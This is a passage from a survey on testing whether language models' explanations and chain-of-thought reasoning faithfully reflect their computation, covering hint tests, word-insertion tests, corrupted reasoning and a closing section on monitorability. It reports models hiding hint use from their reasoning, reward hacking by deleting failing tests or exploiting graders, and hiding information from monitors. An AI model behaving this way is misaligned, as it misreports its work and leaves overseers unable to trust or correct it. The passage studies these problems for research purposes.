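A wrong explanation can pass every swap within a limited group of inputs. Suppose a network that adds three digits, a, b and c, stores a + b. The hypothesis that it stores b + c still passes every swap within a group of inputs where a − c is constant.

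The largest such group is the inputs where a and c are equal, only 10% of all possible inputs. A researcher who reported only the perfect IIA within that group would make a wrong hypothesis look right. Reporting the group's size and what its members have in common would show that the mistake in the hypothesis is confusing a with c. The method is therefore better for finding what is wrong with an explanation than for defending it.

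### When causal scores tie

If several explanations score equally well on a causal test, researchers need another reason to choose among them. When theories fit the same evidence, philosophers compare them by their explanatory virtues, such as simplicity and generality.

In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Simplicity also depends on which operations are treated as basic. XOR takes several steps with AND, OR and NOT, but only one if XOR is itself a basic operation.

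Geiger and colleagues suggest that a simple, general algorithm may sometimes be a better explanation than one with a higher causal score. They value such algorithms mainly because these are more likely to predict what a network will do in new situations. Suppose a network classifies pairs of shapes as the same or different but gets one pair wrong. An algorithm that includes this error matches the network perfectly, while the plain rule "check whether they are the same" misses one case. The plain rule may still be more useful, because it makes it clear that the odd case is a mistake and may predict the network's answers for new shapes more accurately.

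When two explanations fit the results equally well, choosing the simpler one is risky because people tend to find simple explanations convincing. Researchers who don't check its predictions may be choosing it because it sounds plausible. Testing both explanations' predictions about new cases is a safer way to choose between them.

The XOR network can't be tested on new cases, because there are only four inputs and both algorithms give the right output for all of them. But the network may respond differently to further training depending on which algorithm it uses. It might learn AND quickly if it already has a usable variable for "both inputs are 1", but it would have to learn more if its only intermediate variables are "only a" and "only b". Researchers could retrain the network on AND and compare its training time with that of networks known to use each algorithm.

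## Can causal tests check what a language model says about its own reasoning?

Language models can explain their answers, either afterwards or by writing out their steps first. These explanations are fluent whether or not they are faithful. A language model learns to predict human text, and developers then train it to give answers that people rate highly. Both kinds of training favour reasons that a person might plausibly have given, and neither checks those reasons against the activations that produced the answer.

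Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the steps a model writes before its answer don't necessarily cause that answer, even though they may seem more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards. To find out whether they do, testers change the question or the written steps and see how the model responds.

### Adding a hint

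Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. They added a hint to the prompt that favoured one answer, such as a suggestion from the user or a set of worked examples in which the answer was always (A). If the hint changed the model's answer but the written reasoning didn't mention it, they counted the reasoning as unfaithful. The hints often changed answers, and the reasoning rarely mentioned them. However, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that a model can't be expected to report a pattern it hasn't recognised.

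In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omissions.

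Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with more explicit hints. Each of the 498 questions had one wrong answer that all the hints favoured. Young counted a hint as having changed the answer if the model chose the hinted answer with the hint but not without it. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text to the prompt. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a poor predictor of its rate.

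DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model explain the gap, so the higher rates are not evidence that reasoning has become more faithful since 2025.

The result depends heavily on the choice of judge. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 cases with a second method, which accepted any reasoning that matched certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The overall faithfulness rate under this method was 82.6%.

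| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

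With the professor hint, 883 cases passed the keyword method but failed with Sonnet, and only two did the reverse. The reasoning might mention the professor but argue for the answer on other grounds, which counts as a mention but not as reliance. The choice of method also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the keyword method and seventh with Sonnet.

Young also reports 74.4% for keywords alone, but the paper's breakdown by hint averages about 82%, so one of these figures must be wrong. Nobody checked the methods against human labels.

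Many users see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. This gap could arise because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning, though Young takes it as a sign that models suppress the information.

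When a model fails a hint test, someone reading its reasoning would have missed a factor that changed the answer, but a pass shows only that the reasoning disclosed the one factor the tester planted.

### Changing a word

The edit test uses less conspicuous changes. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained an editor to insert words that would change a model's prediction. If the prediction changed and the new explanation didn't mention the inserted words, the explanation failed the test. The editor's insertions and random insertions together exposed unfaithful explanations for up to 59% of the inputs.

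Suppose a model approves a loan for "a driver" but refuses one for "a retired driver", and explains that the applicant's debts are too high. The explanation fails the test because it leaves out "retired", the inserted word that changed the decision. But "retired" may have made the model give more weight to the debts, in which case they were part of the real reason. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion can shift a model's focus to other parts of the input. An explanation can also pass too easily by repeating the whole application, which includes every inserted word.

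The failure rate depends on how the inserted words are chosen. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a GPT model instead of a trained editor. The GPT model makes 20 versions of each input by inserting an adjective before a random noun or an adverb before a random verb. These insertions may change the prediction less often than words chosen to change it, so the failure rates from the two procedures aren't comparable.

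Atanasova and colleagues also ran the reverse test. They built a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checked whether the prediction stayed the same, much as the sufficiency metric does for rationales. The failure rate was up to 14% on one dataset and up to 40% on another. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the difference to the datasets having separate rules for turning explanations into inputs.

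### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues altered the written reasoning and kept the question the same. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning short and had the model answer immediately. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

One question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. This shows that its answer depended on the number in its written reasoning.

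How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied widely. Writing out the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. On seven of the eight question sets, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the large model, probably because the large model could answer more of the questions without writing out its reasoning.

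If the answer stays the same without the written reasoning, the model didn't need that text to reach it. The text may still accurately describe how the model reached the answer, as Lanham and colleagues recognise. A model may also correct an inserted mistake, which would look the same as not using the reasoning. If the answer does change, the text influenced it, but something the text doesn't mention may have too.

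Lanham and colleagues also checked whether the text helped for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Replacing the text with rows of dots, which allowed the model as much computation, didn't improve accuracy over answering directly. Paraphrasing the text made almost no difference, so the benefit didn't seem to come from a code hidden in the wording. But the reasoning in these tests averaged four sentences, while the models in Young's study typically wrote between about 800 and 3,800 tokens (words or parts of words), so the results may not apply to those models.

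### Unfaithful or just incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test doesn't distinguish inaccurate reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a network, so reasoning that leaves out a hint may still be accurate.

They first ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed. When they replaced the failed texts with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% of cases in one setting. They also trained the models to forget individual reasoning steps. For one model, at least half of the texts they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

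Next they generated the reasoning many times and measured the chance that at least one of k attempts mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% for one model at k = 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in tags or black squares that marked the answer, it hardly rose as k increased.

Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that the reasoning was incomplete rather than only occasionally faithful. But the chance that at least one attempt will mention the hint rises with more attempts unless the chance per attempt is zero or one. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent attempts would have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once. A user normally sees one attempt, which would leave out the hint 87% of the time.

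Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a hint affects the answer. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer. The researchers compared:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written after the hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

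Suppose the probability is 0.1 with the original question and reasoning, 0.3 if the tester adds only the hint, and 0.4 if the tester instead inserts only the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint. The direct effect is then 0.2 and the indirect effect is 0.3.

The professor hint had a clear indirect effect on all three small models in every task, even though their reasoning never mentioned it. The reasoning text therefore influenced the answer and wasn't just added after the model had settled on one. But the same effect would appear if the hint led the model to write a persuasive case for the wrong answer, and a reader would see that case but not why the model made it. Calling such reasoning "incomplete" seems too mild, at least if the reader wants to know whether the model would have reached the same answer without the hint.

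The language model that judged whether the reasoning mentioned a hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the tests with the dots and the forgotten steps on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

### Opposite verdicts on the same explanation

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two metrics to the same self-explanations. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the metrics gave opposite verdicts on 48.3% of the explanations on average:

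| Model | Opposite verdicts on ECQA |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.8% |

The average over all six datasets was 50.4%. Two people labelling explanations by tossing coins would also disagree about half the time.

One metric has the model rewrite its explanation to support a different answer, then answer the same question given the rewritten explanation. The original explanation passes if the model switches to the new answer.

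The other metric averages three scores. The first comes from a very similar rewriting test. For the second, questions are generated from the explanation, and the score is the share that the model judges answerable from it. For the third, the model names five important keywords, and the tester deletes all five together, then only one at a time. Each time, the model should recognise that it no longer has enough information.

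Both metrics include a rewriting test, so much of the disagreement probably comes from the other two scores and the pass mark. If the pass mark is 0.6, an explanation that scores 0 on rewriting, 1 on questions and 0.8 on keywords passes with an average of 0.6, but would probably fail the first metric. An explanation that scores 1, 0.6 and 0 on the same tests fails with an average of 0.53, but would probably pass the first metric.

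The pass mark is also relative, because Dhaini and colleagues set it at the cutoff for the top quarter of explanations for each model and dataset. Well over a quarter of Llama-3.3-70B's ECQA explanations (42%) passed this metric and failed the other, so many must have tied at the cutoff. A different pass mark could change the rate of disagreement considerably.

Both rewriting tests measure how the model responds to an explanation someone gives it. A model that follows any explanation it reads would pass even if its original explanation were made up.

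### Do these tests measure only consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like these measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together, and not whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation. One part of a network could produce an answer while another part produces an explanation that fits the answer but does not describe how the network reached it.

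Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that affect the answer with those that affect the explanation. It calculates Shapley values for both and checks how closely they agree. They ran it alongside the existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed widely. They class CC-SHAP as a consistency measure too, since two separate mechanisms could respond to the same words.

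The objection is strongest for explanations written after the answer. Reasoning written beforehand is part of the computation, because the text is input to the model when it produces the answer. Changing that text therefore intervenes on an intermediate step, much like replacing an activation. This test can show that the model used what it wrote, but not how it came to write it or what else it used.

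Zaman and Srivastava reply that researchers should combine several kinds of test, including some that go beyond the model's outputs. One such test changes the model's weights by training it to forget a reasoning step. This test is still indirect, because the training may also change something unrelated to that step.

### Looking inside

Zaman and Srivastava also examined activations using the logit lens, a method that translates them into the words they most strongly promote. Words related to the hint sometimes ranked among the top five even when the written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Like a successful probe, this shows that the information was present but doesn't establish that the model used it.

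*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses interventions more directly to explain classifiers that combine text and images, such as one that detects hateful memes. A separate language model, GPT-2 Small, receives the classifier's internal representation of a meme and writes an explanation. A copy of the classifier's final layers must then reproduce the original prediction from GPT-2 Small's output. During training, the researchers swap matching activations in the classifier and the copy, and penalise any difference between the results.

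The paper presents a proof that the whole explaining system is a causal abstraction of the classifier. But the copy receives the scores that GPT-2 gave to every word in its vocabulary, added up over the whole text, rather than the finished explanation. Those scores could contain the information needed for the prediction even if the words people read do not. GPT-2 also learned to write from human explanations, which encourages plausible text. And because a separate model writes the explanations, they are not self-explanations.

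A researcher could test a self-explanation more directly by finding and changing the activations that seem to represent a factor the explanation leaves out. Suppose a model's reasons for refusing a loan never mention ethnicity. The researcher finds a direction in activation space that seems to represent ethnicity, copies in the value from another applicant's run, and checks whether the recommendation changes. Zaman and Srivastava cite a 2025 study in which Karvonen and Marks intervened on such representations to reduce racial and gender bias.

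If the recommendation changed, that would be good evidence that the explanation left out something important, provided the swap didn't activate a dormant pathway. If the recommendation stayed the same, the researcher might have found the wrong direction.

### Reasoning that a monitor can use

Developers also want to read a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour. This requires monitorability, which means that a reader can tell from the reasoning whether the model is engaging in the behaviour they are looking for. Young cites Meek and colleagues as distinguishing monitorability from faithfulness, and Baker and colleagues as arguing that reasoning can be very useful to a monitor without being completely faithful.

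Suppose a coding model plans to delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can stop it if the reasoning mentions the plan, even if the reasoning is wrong about why the model chose a particular function. Accurate reasoning that omits the plan would give the monitor no reason to intervene.

Training can make such omissions more common. In Anthropic's 2025 study, some models learned during training to exploit hints for a higher reward, but mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Researchers have also shown that models can hide information from a monitor in ordinary-looking text.

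Monitorability is easier to measure than faithfulness, because a tester can set up situations in which a model misbehaves and count how often a monitor catches it by reading the model's reasoning. The tester needs to know what the model did, but not everything that led to it. The result applies only to the kinds of misbehaviour the tester included. For example, a monitor that catches a model deleting tests may still miss a model that has learned to exploit the grader.
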